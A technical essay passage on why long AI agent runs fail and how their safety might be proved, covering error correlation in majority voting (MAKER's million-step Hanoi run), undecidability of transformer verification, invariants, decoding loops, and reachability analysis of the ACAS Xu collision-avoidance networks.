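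The rate changes from one generation of models to the next. The best 50% horizon was 59 minutes in early 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, according to the update, the latest models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 times the early 2025 figure, though the two figures come from partly different sets of tasks. The estimates also depend on the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

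### Whether errors are independent

A model's errors are correlated across repeated attempts at the same task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when a model attempted a METR task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent and success depended only on the model and how long the task takes people, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

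When errors cluster in certain tasks, the argument that they accumulate over long runs is weaker, but retrying also helps less. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps on average and its runs last 100 steps. If the errors are independent, 37% of runs are error-free. If they all occur in the 1% of tasks where the agent gets every step wrong, 99% of runs are error-free. With retries, six independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would include at least one success 98% of the time, but retrying could never take GPT-5 beyond the two-thirds of tasks on which it sometimes or always succeeds.

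### Voting before each step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, challenged the assumption that errors are fatal to a long run. They built MAKER, which tries to catch an error before it affects the run, and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that had to write out the whole solution had managed five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, before their success rate fell sharply.

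MAKER uses a fresh model call for each move. The prompt states the rule for choosing moves, the previous move and the current positions, and the call returns the next move and the resulting positions. Several calls answer the same question. The program discards any answer that is too long or badly formatted, without repairing it, and counts identical answers among the rest until one is k votes ahead of every other. The winning move and positions go into the prompt for the next move.

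#### The whole-run formula

Suppose each vote is correct with probability p, above one half, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k correct ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) · (1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w · (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. Every winning sequence has a losing partner of this kind, so the same ratio gives the odds for the step as a whole, and the correct answer wins with probability

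> 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the steps are independent, all s of them are correct with probability

> (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

At p = 99.9%, this gives:

| Lead required, k | Chance that one step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of getting a step right by 999, so a lead of four would give the same 99.9% chance of success over a billion steps. The lead k needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Less accurate models need a larger lead. With 90% accuracy per step, a 95% chance of completing the million steps needs k = 8.

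Voting needs few calls here because each call makes only one move. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a call that made 1,000 moves would get them all right 37% of the time. A call that made 10,000 would do so about once in 22,000 attempts, so the correct answer would almost never get enough votes to win. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. With one step per call and k = 3, voting takes about three calls per step.

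#### The run

Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning stage, because it had the lowest projected cost among the commercial models they compared. They set k = 3 and limited each answer to 750 tokens. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the formula predicts.

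The run shows that a system built on an unreliable model can carry out a very long procedure correctly. It is much weaker evidence about the failure rate, because after one clean run the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence still allows a failure rate of up to 95%. The 99.9% in the table comes from the formula and depends on its assumption that errors are independent.

### Shared errors in the million-step run

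Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. Errors therefore don't always recur on the same steps, but the test could have missed rare steps on which the model always fails. If there were one such step in 10,000, a test of this size would have a 37% chance of including none of them, and the full puzzle would contain about 100.

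The full run was a sharper test of whether errors were independent. If they were, the first two votes should both be wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. This happened much more often when the program accepted long answers, and more often still when it also repaired bad formatting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, against about 0.1% for shorter ones, because a model that had become confused tended to keep writing. Discarding suspect answers removed some of the shared errors but barely changed the average error rate. The average error rate of single answers can therefore miss the correlations that determine whether voting works.

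Step 10,241 needed 18 votes for an answer to win by three, so at least eight of the votes must have been wrong. If errors were independent and occurred once in a thousand votes, the chance of eight or more wrong votes out of 18 would be about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so this step must have been much harder for the model than the others. The sample answers in the paper show why. In the correct answer, the top disk on one peg is disk 2, the last in that peg's list. In two wrong answers, the model read the list from the other end, took disk 14 as the top disk and made the same illegal move, but wrote the resulting positions differently.

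That difference helped because MAKER counts two answers as the same only if both the move and the positions match, which split the wrong votes between two candidates. If the program had compared only the moves, the correct one would have been at most two votes ahead after 18 votes, and voting would have continued. The correct answer's lead over each rival grew with further samples, so it would probably have won anyway, but this step came close to the formula's "worst case" of a single wrong answer.

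### What the result depended on

The prompt contained a complete strategy. It told the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution and not the discovery of a strategy. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they had models break the problem into parts and vote on the breakdown. The system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones, which is encouraging, but these problems take far fewer than a million steps.

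Each call also received all the relevant puzzle state, because the positions of 20 disks fit in a few lines. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. An agent on such a task doesn't know the full state, and its next step can depend on anything it has read so far, so a prompt short enough to keep each call focused might leave out a fact it needs.

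Voting also needs answers that a program can compare. A Hanoi move has one correct form, but two good emails or two good bug fixes rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The judge would make errors of its own, which the formula doesn't account for.

Finally, MAKER does not change the puzzle until the vote is over, and a wrong vote costs a fraction of a cent, so it can afford many of them. After the vote, the program passes on the winning positions and no later call checks them, so an error that wins the vote is not corrected.

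### When the samples share a wrong belief

Suppose an agent clearing disk space must decide whether to delete a folder called "old_backups". The folder holds the only copy of last year's accounts, but nothing in the listing shows this. Each call judges the folder by its name, and 60% of calls conclude that it is safe to delete. The correct answer therefore has p = 0.4. It wins 40% of the time with one vote, 23% if voting continues until one answer leads by three, and 1.7% if the required lead is ten. When p is below one half, requiring a larger lead makes the correct answer less likely to win, while the larger majority makes the decision look better supported.

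Let φ be the share of steps on which a wrong belief of this kind wins the vote. If these steps are scattered at random, a run of s steps succeeds with probability at most

> (1 − φ)^s

whatever k is. With φ = 1 in a million, a run as long as MAKER's succeeds at most 35% of the time. This puts back the floor that the accumulation argument needs, at a level that depends on shared errors and not on the model's average accuracy. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs shared their failures too.

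Lowering φ requires voters that differ in whatever causes the error. The votes in the Hanoi run came from one model at temperature 0 or 0.1, where samples vary little. Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the prompt for each call and using more varied agents. Rewording helps when the wording caused the error, as it may have done at step 10,241. It doesn't help with the folder, because every version of the prompt lacks the same fact, and a different model would have to guess too. An attacker who controls a web page that all the voters read can deliberately cause a shared error. In these cases the agent needs new information, for example from opening the files, more than additional votes.

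### When an action can't be undone

Agents can also recover after an error has taken effect, for example by reading the error message from a failed command and trying something else. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that models had become markedly better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating them. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and recovers from 95% of its mistakes, it makes a fatal error on 0.05% of steps. Its chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 61%. The chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but 20 times more slowly.

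An agent can't recover a deleted file that has no backup. Suppose a run contains ten permanent deletions, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one wrong deletion is about 1%, however good the agent is at fixing its other mistakes. A vote with k = 3 before each deletion would reduce this to about one in 100 million if the errors were independent. But if a misleading folder name leads nearly every voter to approve a wrong deletion in one case out of 10,000, the chance for the run is about one in 1,000, and a larger k won't lower it. For irreversible actions, the rate of shared errors matters most, and it is also the hardest to measure.

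Sometimes a vote can't happen before the action. An agent may be able to check a supplier's account details only by sending a payment, and if three calls each sent one to compare the results, they would make three payments. A vote can also be out of date if somebody saves a new file in the folder between the decision and the deletion. Moving the files to a holding area and deleting them a month later avoids both problems in the folder example. A wrong choice can then be reversed for a month, and in that time somebody who knows something the voters didn't may notice that a file is missing.

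## Guarantees for sequences of any length

An agent that watches a server for faults may run for years with no planned end, so its owner would want a guarantee that holds however long it runs. Because errors accumulate, no such guarantee is possible if the per-step failure probability stays at or above some fixed positive level, however small. At a constant one in a million per step, half of all runs fail by about step 693,000, and an endless run is certain to fail.

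### Rates that fall fast enough

An endless run can have a positive chance of staying safe only if the failure rate falls along the way. Let h_t be the probability that step t fails, given that all earlier steps were safe. The chance of never failing is then

> (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃) …

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, prove that if every h_t is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. They study when a model's text is certain to end, so their h_t is the chance that the text ends at step t, but the same result holds when h_t is the chance of a failure.

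A failure rate per step that falls to zero may still fall too slowly to prevent eventual failure. If the rate at step t is h_t = 1/(t + 1), starting at t = 1, the chance of getting through T steps without failing is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1). This chance tends to zero as T grows, so the run eventually fails with probability 1. If the rate is instead 1/(e^t + 1), starting at t = 0, the first four rates are 50%, 27%, 12% and 4.7%. The sum of all the rates is finite, so the run has a positive chance of never failing, in this case 29.8%.

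To limit the total risk of an endless run to δ, a developer could allow step t a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²), because these allowances add up to δ. For δ = 1%, the allowance at step 1,000 is about 6 × 10⁻⁹. By the rule of three, certifying that would take about 500 million samples of step 1,000 without a failure, and step 10,000 would take a hundred times as many. Sampling soon becomes impractical, and there is no obvious reason for a model with fixed weights to become safer this quickly.

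Plain sampling creates a further obstacle. Du and colleagues prove that text from a transformer with a fixed number of layers ends with probability 1. The network's internal values stay within fixed limits however long the context is, so the probability of the end token never falls below some floor ξ above zero. The same argument applies to every other token, so a command of m tokens has a probability of at least ξ^m wherever it could start. If a program calls the model endlessly, the model will eventually write any given command, including a forbidden one, unless the decoding rule or some other software blocks it. The wait could be far longer than the age of the universe, so this result is more a limit on what anyone can prove than a prediction of what will happen.

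In practice, then, a guarantee for runs of any length has to show that a violation is impossible at every step.

### What an algorithm can decide

A yes-or-no question about a class of systems is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every system in the class. The best-known undecidable question is whether a given computer program ever stops, which is called the halting problem.

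In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a whole text and return one verdict. They ask whether a given network returns 1 for at least one text, of any length. Most verification tasks include this problem, since an output of 1 can mean that the text violates the specification.

For a class of transformers with hardmax attention, in which each position attends only to the positions with the highest score, it is undecidable whether any text makes a given network return 1. The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a network. The puzzle gives a finite set of tile types, rules about which tiles may be neighbors, a first tile and a last tile. A player has to fill a staircase, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, and may choose the number of rows. No algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether a solution exists.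 A text can list the tiles row by row, and a transformer with four layers can check the list. Two layers work out each tile's row and column, the third compares each tile with its neighbors, and the fourth combines the results. The network returns 1 only for a correct solution, so an algorithm that could tell whether any text gets a 1 could also decide whether any tiling puzzle has a solution.

The result still holds if the number of bits in the network's arithmetic grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Two other restrictions make the question decidable, at a cost:

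| Restriction | Decidable? | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None, or slowly growing precision | No | |
| At most n tokens, with n itself counted in the size of the problem | Yes | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, with only the digits of n counted | Yes | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Any length, fixed number of bits, repeating position codes | Yes | At most NEXPTIME |
| Any length, fixed number of bits, any position codes | Yes | At least NEXPTIME |

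Verifying an ordinary network for one pass is also NP-complete, and existing tools often manage it in practice. NEXPTIME problems are much harder. In the hardest cases, even checking a guessed answer takes time exponential in the size of the problem. The completeness results apply to classes of transformers at least as expressive as the one in the undecidability proof.

Fixed-width numbers limit the search because they let the network distinguish only a limited number of situations. If the network accepts a very long text, it will still accept that text after some stretch is removed. Repeated removals leave an accepted text whose length is at most exponential in the size of the network, so the search can stop at that length.

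Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange did not know whether their negative result would carry over to softmax attention, which real models use. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) showed that a similar question is undecidable for softmax transformers with just two attention layers and no information about word order. These networks can still count tokens and test polynomial conditions on the counts. For example, one network could accept a text only if x² = 2y² + 1, where x is the number of a's and y the number of b's, so it would accept "aaabb" because 9 = 8 + 1. Deciding whether such a network accepts at least one text amounts to deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial equation.

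These theorems rule out a method that is sound, complete and automatic for the whole class, but they still allow proofs about individual networks and sound tools that sometimes answer "unknown".

### Models that write out their reasoning

The networks above answer after one pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps can do more, because it can read the steps it has already written. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that such softmax transformers can carry out any computation a computer program can, if there is no limit on how much they write. Earlier proofs needed hardmax attention.

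The proof has the transformer imitate a counter machine, a very simple computer with a finite list of states and a few counters. At each step, the machine checks which counters are zero, changes them by fixed amounts and moves to its next state. Such machines are slow but can compute anything a normal computer can. The transformer writes one token to record each step, and its attention layers recover a counter's value by counting the earlier tokens. If the token for "add one" has appeared seven times and the token for "subtract one" five times, the counter stands at two. Without relative position encodings, which give the network the distance between two tokens, this works for inputs made of a single repeated letter but not for all inputs. For example, the programs that the proof translates into transformers then cannot recognize palindromes.

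For any computer program, one can build a transformer that simulates it, writing harmless tokens while the program runs and a forbidden token if it stops. An algorithm that could tell, for every such transformer, whether the forbidden token ever appears would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. The same approach works for most other properties of a model's eventual output, including whether it ever finishes. The construction assumes that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Under plain sampling, the question is again how probable the forbidden token is.

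The construction is far from practical because it needs exponentially more tokens than the imitated machine has steps, and ever more precise numbers. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) give a more realistic construction, a transformer that rounds its internal values and imitates a machine for up to a chosen number of steps. Its depth and width grow only with the logarithm of that number, and it writes a number of tokens proportional to the machine's steps. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

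Brösamle and Eckstein stress that even if a network can represent a computation, training may not find it. A trained model may be much more predictable than the worst set of weights. But a verifier that works for every set of weights would have to predict the behavior of arbitrary programs.

### The objection that real models are finite

Deployed models are finite systems because they use numbers with a fixed number of bits and a context window of limited length, so questions about them are decidable.

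*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves that, in a single pass, softmax transformers with fixed precision and no position encodings recognize exactly the patterns that a certain kind of finite automaton can. An automaton reads a text one symbol at a time and moves between finitely many states, and automata of this kind never return to a state they have left. These transformers can therefore check whether an a, a b and a c appear in that order, but not whether brackets balance, even if the nesting depth is limited. In experiments, trained transformers made no errors on texts longer than those in training when the theory allows the pattern, but made errors on the other patterns.

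Text generation with a fixed window is also finite. Suppose a program keeps only the latest 100,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000. The contents of the window determine the probabilities of the next token, and the draw determines the next window, so the whole process is a Markov chain. Du and colleagues give a formula for the probability that such a chain ever stops:

> s (I − P)⁻¹ t

Here P is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another, s lists the starting probabilities, t the probability of stopping from each state, and I is the identity matrix. The table leaves out states that the chain can't reach or from which it can't stop. In one of their examples, a model starts in state a, where it writes another a with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise switches to b. After a b, it writes only more b's, so it never stops. The probability that the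 chain ever stops is therefore 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or one third. If "stopping" means committing a violation, the same calculation gives the probability that a run ever commits one, however long it is.

For the language model, P would have (10⁵)^(10⁵) = 10^500,000 rows, far more than the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The question is decidable in principle, but no computer could answer it by listing the states.

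There is also no shortcut that works for every network. Automata-based verification depends on finding a small automaton that behaves like the network. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that, for a simplified type of attention that reads from one position at a time, deciding whether two transformers are equivalent can take memory exponential in their size, because a small transformer can encode a very large counter. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes a way to approximate transformers by automata, but states that automata-based verification of practical language models "has remained elusive".

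A tool with external memory removes the finite bound. Suppose an agent can read and write a file, and its window holds only a short table of instructions, its current state and the symbol at one place in the file. It looks up the instruction, writes a new symbol, moves one place left or right and updates its state. This is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a small model that can look up entries in a table can run it. If the file can grow without limit, whether the agent ever takes a forbidden action is undecidable again. A real disk is finite too, but a one-terabyte disk has about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion possible contents, so a proof has to avoid listing the states, just as it would for an infinite system.

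### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves, so it stays true for runs of any length. If no state that satisfies the invariant is a violation, no run can reach a violation.

Suppose a robot starts at position 0 on an endless line and moves two places left or right at each step. It can reach infinitely many positions, so we can't list them all to check whether it ever reaches position 7. Instead, we can use an invariant, which here is that the robot's position is always even. The starting position is even, and moving two places from an even position leads to another even position. Since 7 is odd, the robot never reaches it.

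"The robot is not at 7" is also true throughout every run, but it can't serve as the invariant because it is true at 5, and one step from 5 leads to 7. The proof needs the stronger fact that the robot never reaches 5 either. Finding a condition that excludes the violation and is preserved by every step is the creative part of the proof, and no algorithm can do it for every system.

#### Recurrent networks

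*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) automated the search for invariants of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. The earlier method was to unroll the network, making one copy for each step, and verify the copies as one large network. This quickly becomes too slow as sequences get longer, because verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

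In their toy example, the network adds each input to its memory and replaces a negative result with zero. The inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the claim is that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The proposed invariant is that the memory is at most 3(t − 1) when step t begins. This holds at step 1, when the memory is 0. If it holds at step t, the new memory is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds at step t + 1. The output at step 5 is then at most 15, which proves the claim. A verifier for ordinary networks can check both the step from t to t + 1 and the output bound if it treats the memory as an extra input that may take any value the invariant allows.

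Their program finds the number 3 by assuming that the memory is bounded by some multiple of t − 1 and searching for the multiple. If the verifier finds a step that breaks the bound, the program loosens it. If the bound holds but doesn't imply the claim, the program tightens it. When several memory units feed into each other, loosening one bound can break another, so the program uses an optimization solver to choose the bounds together.

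The method proved 1,919 of 2,850 robustness claims (67%) on six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each, with 2 to 8 memory units in each recurrent layer. It left the rest undecided, and its median time was about 5 seconds. On a smaller network and a sequence of 180 steps, it took 2.5 seconds, while unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

These proofs still cover only a stated number of steps. The bound 3(t − 1) grows with time, and in the toy network six inputs of 3 push the output to 18. A proof for sequences of any length needs a bound that stays constant. If the toy network halved its memory before adding each input, "the memory is at most 6" would be such a bound. Each step would preserve it, since 6/2 + 3 = 6, which makes it an invariant.

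#### Transformer programs

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) prove facts about small programs that hold for texts of every length. The programs are written in C-RASP, a language in which programs count how many earlier positions meet some condition and compare the counts. Researchers designed C-RASP to capture what transformers can learn and then apply to texts longer than those in training. For instance, a four-rule program recognizes balanced brackets. It counts opening and closing brackets, records a violation wherever the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones, and accepts if the totals are equal and it has recorded no violation.

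Jiang, Hague and colleagues translate these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems in which every variable is an endless stream of values. An existing checker, Kind 2, tries to prove that a condition holds at every position of the stream. One application is shortening a program without changing which texts it accepts. A search proposes a shorter version, and Kind 2 either proves that the two versions agree on all texts or returns a text on which they differ. The search uses that text to guide its next attempt. This succeeded within 300 seconds for 15 of 18 benchmark patterns, and the checks took 10 to 91 seconds in total for each pattern.

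The patterns involve simple rules such as "more a's than b's". The proofs apply to the programs, not to any trained network. The search learns programs directly from examples, so a transformer trained on the same examples could behave differently. Jiang, Hague and colleagues leave programs that write out their reasoning to future work.

For a large language model, whether a condition is an invariant also depends on the decoding rule. Plain sampling can produce any token at any step, so a condition on the text that a single token can break isn't an invariant unless the decoding rule excludes that token or a program checks each output and blocks the token before it takes effect. If each step preserves the condition only with high probability, the bound weakens as the sequence gets longer, although control engineers have certificates that handle random disturbances more carefully.

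### Text that never ends

Whether a model's output ever ends can depend on the decoding rule. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) constructs a model that always ranks the end token last. Its text ends with probability 1 under plain sampling, but never ends if the decoding rule drops even the lowest-ranked token at each step, as greedy decoding, top-k and top-p can.

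The problem also appears in trained models. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text, 12% of a simple recurrent network's greedy continuations reached the limit, but none of its plain samples did. For a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, 38% of greedy continuations reached a limit of 500 tokens.

One remedy is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. This guarantees that the text will end, but not that it will end soon. If the end token has a probability of exactly 0.1% at each step, 22% of texts are longer than 1,500 tokens. Another remedy is to build the network so that the probability of the end token rises at every step. In GPT-2, this removed all the overlong texts but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

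Instruction-tuned models loop less, but according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), severe looping has returned with reasoning models, perhaps because their training data contains so much backtracking and rechecking. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) examines DRY, a decoding rule that penalizes tokens for extending a repeated passage. For some loops the penalty has an upper limit, so a model that assigns a high enough probability to the next repetition keeps looping. On five models, adding a term that counts repetitions eliminated the loops that ran to the token limit. But DRY itself lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 14.2 percentage points.

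Most deployments cap the length of responses. A cap guarantees termination and makes the set of possible responses finite, so every question about them is decidable in principle. But reaching the cap doesn't show why the model kept generating. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts a response as a persistent loop only if it reaches the cap and keeps repeating the same wording, because a response can reach the cap for other reasons, such as endless reconsideration without repetition.

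A cap also does not ensure that stopping is safe. An agent may reach its limit after deleting an old file but before writing the new one, and so lose the data. The specification therefore has to cover runs that the cap cuts short. In addition, some agent programs summarize a full context and continue from the summary. Brösamle and Eckstein show that a transformer working this way can simulate a machine for any number of steps, as long as the machine's memory fits in the summary. The cap then limits only each segment between summaries, so bounding the whole run also requires a limit on the number of segments.

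## Closed-loop safety when the environment is modelled

An agent's run depends on how its environment responds, so proving an invariant of its runs requires a description of the possible responses. For aircraft, cars and robots, equations of motion provide that description, and the most developed proofs about neural networks in a closed loop concern such machines. A closed loop is safe, relative to an environment model, if no run that starts in an allowed initial state and follows the model ever reaches an unsafe state. An input–output property constrains only one forward pass, not what happens afterwards.

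### Why one-pass proofs don't rule out collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones. Every second it gives the drone, called the ownship, one of five advisories: turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn. The original design looks up the advisory in tables. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020), the tables take up over 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, while the 45 neural networks that researchers trained to replace them take up about 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), and the speeds of both aircraft.

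These networks became the standard benchmark for one-pass proofs. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists ten properties of them, which yield 186 test problems. One property requires a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

Networks can satisfy this property and still cause a collision. Suppose they alternate each second between advising a weak left turn and a weak right turn. Every forward pass advises a turn, but the drone flies almost straight into the intruder. The property doesn't constrain how long a turn lasts, whether the next advisory reverses it, or how far apart the aircraft end up.

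A proof about one pass through a network is more useful when combined with a proof about the rest of the system. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, give the example of a car whose network classifies images of traffic lights. One proof shows that the car stops within three seconds whenever the network outputs "red". Another shows that the network outputs "red" for every image within some distance of a known picture of a red light. Together they prove that the car stops for all of those images. The proof covers no other images, so the car also needs a monitor that recognizes unfamiliar inputs and takes a fail-safe action. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) takes a similar approach to vertical collision avoidance for aircraft. An earlier proof established a range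 of safe behavior, and the verifier looks for regions where the networks leave that range.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove closed-loop safety for the ACAS Xu networks directly. Their environment model assumes conditions that favor the system, with perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory exactly and at once, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Each run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range, and is unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The drone can fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 1,200.

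State quantization rounds the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before the network receives them. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so a verifier can run it on each one instead of reasoning about its layers. This works for a network of any size or type, as long as it has few input variables.

The search starts from the collisions and goes back in time:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small groups, each with a particular last advisory.
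2. For each group, calculate exactly which states lead there in one second under that advisory.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of these earlier states, and keep only the states where the system would really have given that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain.

If no states remain, no run can end in that group of collisions. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

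A coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 groups to check. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the starting positions on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case the ownship was flying slowly and couldn't get out of the way, although it began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range. In another, the intruder was approaching from behind and the ownship was already moving off its path, but the system steered it back into danger. A third collision followed a sudden switch from a weak left to a strong right turn. The switch came when the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, two numbers for the same direction, and this jump probably caused the error.

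Most of these collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, the verifier checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved that no collision was possible. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, it found a collision at 964.1.

Bak and Tran confirmed the collisions on the original networks, but their proof covers only the version that rounds its inputs. They proved that if the verifier keeps halving the grid spacing, it will eventually either prove the rounded system safe or find a collision in the original. So it may stop with a proof for the rounded system even though the original is unsafe. A manufacturer could make the proof apply to the aircraft by installing the rounding step in it, which usually reduces performance slightly.

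The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Because the proof covers every starting position, it would probably catch a similar encounter that begins a fraction of a second earlier or later, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The proof also assumes perfect sensors, so it doesn't cover a real flight with noisy ones. A collision found under that assumption is still strong evidence of a fault in the controller.

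#### What random simulation found

Bak and Tran also simulated 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions, and repeated this 100 times for each of two settings.

| | Same altitude throughout | Altitudes converging |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe runs per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any unsafe simulated run | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Ownship speed in a collision found by the backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

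The simulations missed the collisions at unusual speeds, even with 150 million runs per setting. At equal altitude, every simulated collision involved an intruder faster than 927 feet per second, but the backward search found one with an intruder at 390.1 feet per second.

When the altitudes converge, a single batch of 1.5 million runs has about a 93% chance of containing no collision. A tester who saw that result could correctly conclude, by the rule of three, that fewer than about two random encounters in a million end in a collision, but the claim that every encounter is safe would still be false. A system can also steer some aircraft into collisions they would otherwise have avoided and still do well on a measure that regulators and designers often use, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system.

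### Forward reachability

Most other tools work forwards. They start from a set containing every possible initial state, calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach one step later, and repeat. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe. The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so the tools replace them with simpler, slightly larger ones, such as boxes. This over-approximation keeps the method sound, but each step starts from the enlarged set and enlarges it again.

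Repeatedly enclosing the possible positions in an upright box can quickly overstate how far they extend. Suppose the positions form an upright square one meter wide, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees about its center. The square stays the same size and is back where it started after eight steps. An upright box around the rotated square has to be √2 times as wide, so if the tool rotates that box and encloses it again at every step, the box is 16 meters wide after eight steps.

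A controller adds another source of error. The network might give different advisories in different parts of a large box, and the tool then has to follow all of them. With five possible advisories, the number of boxes can multiply by up to five every second. Clavière and colleagues limit this by merging nearby boxes that have the same advisory, which makes the boxes larger.

They also divide the initial states into small pieces, because smaller boxes grow less. For ACAS Xu they used 198,764 pieces, fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second, and assumed equal altitude and a sensor range of 8,000 feet. After 12 days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the initial states, over continuous time and for the original networks. They could not determine whether the other 9.7% were safe. These were mostly encounters in which the intruder approached from the left or right, which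 suggests where a drone should switch to a simpler backup controller.

Julian and Kochenderfer used forward reachability on two simplified systems inspired by the ACAS X family. The reachable set stopped changing after 29 seconds without horizontal separation in one system and after 115 seconds without vertical separation in the other. An unchanging reachable set is invariant, so their proofs hold for all later times, although they check safety only once a second, as Bak and Tran's do. Verifying the horizontal system took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's search took about a minute to prove safety at the same two fixed speeds for the larger ACAS Xu networks, with rounded inputs.

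#### The 2026 competition

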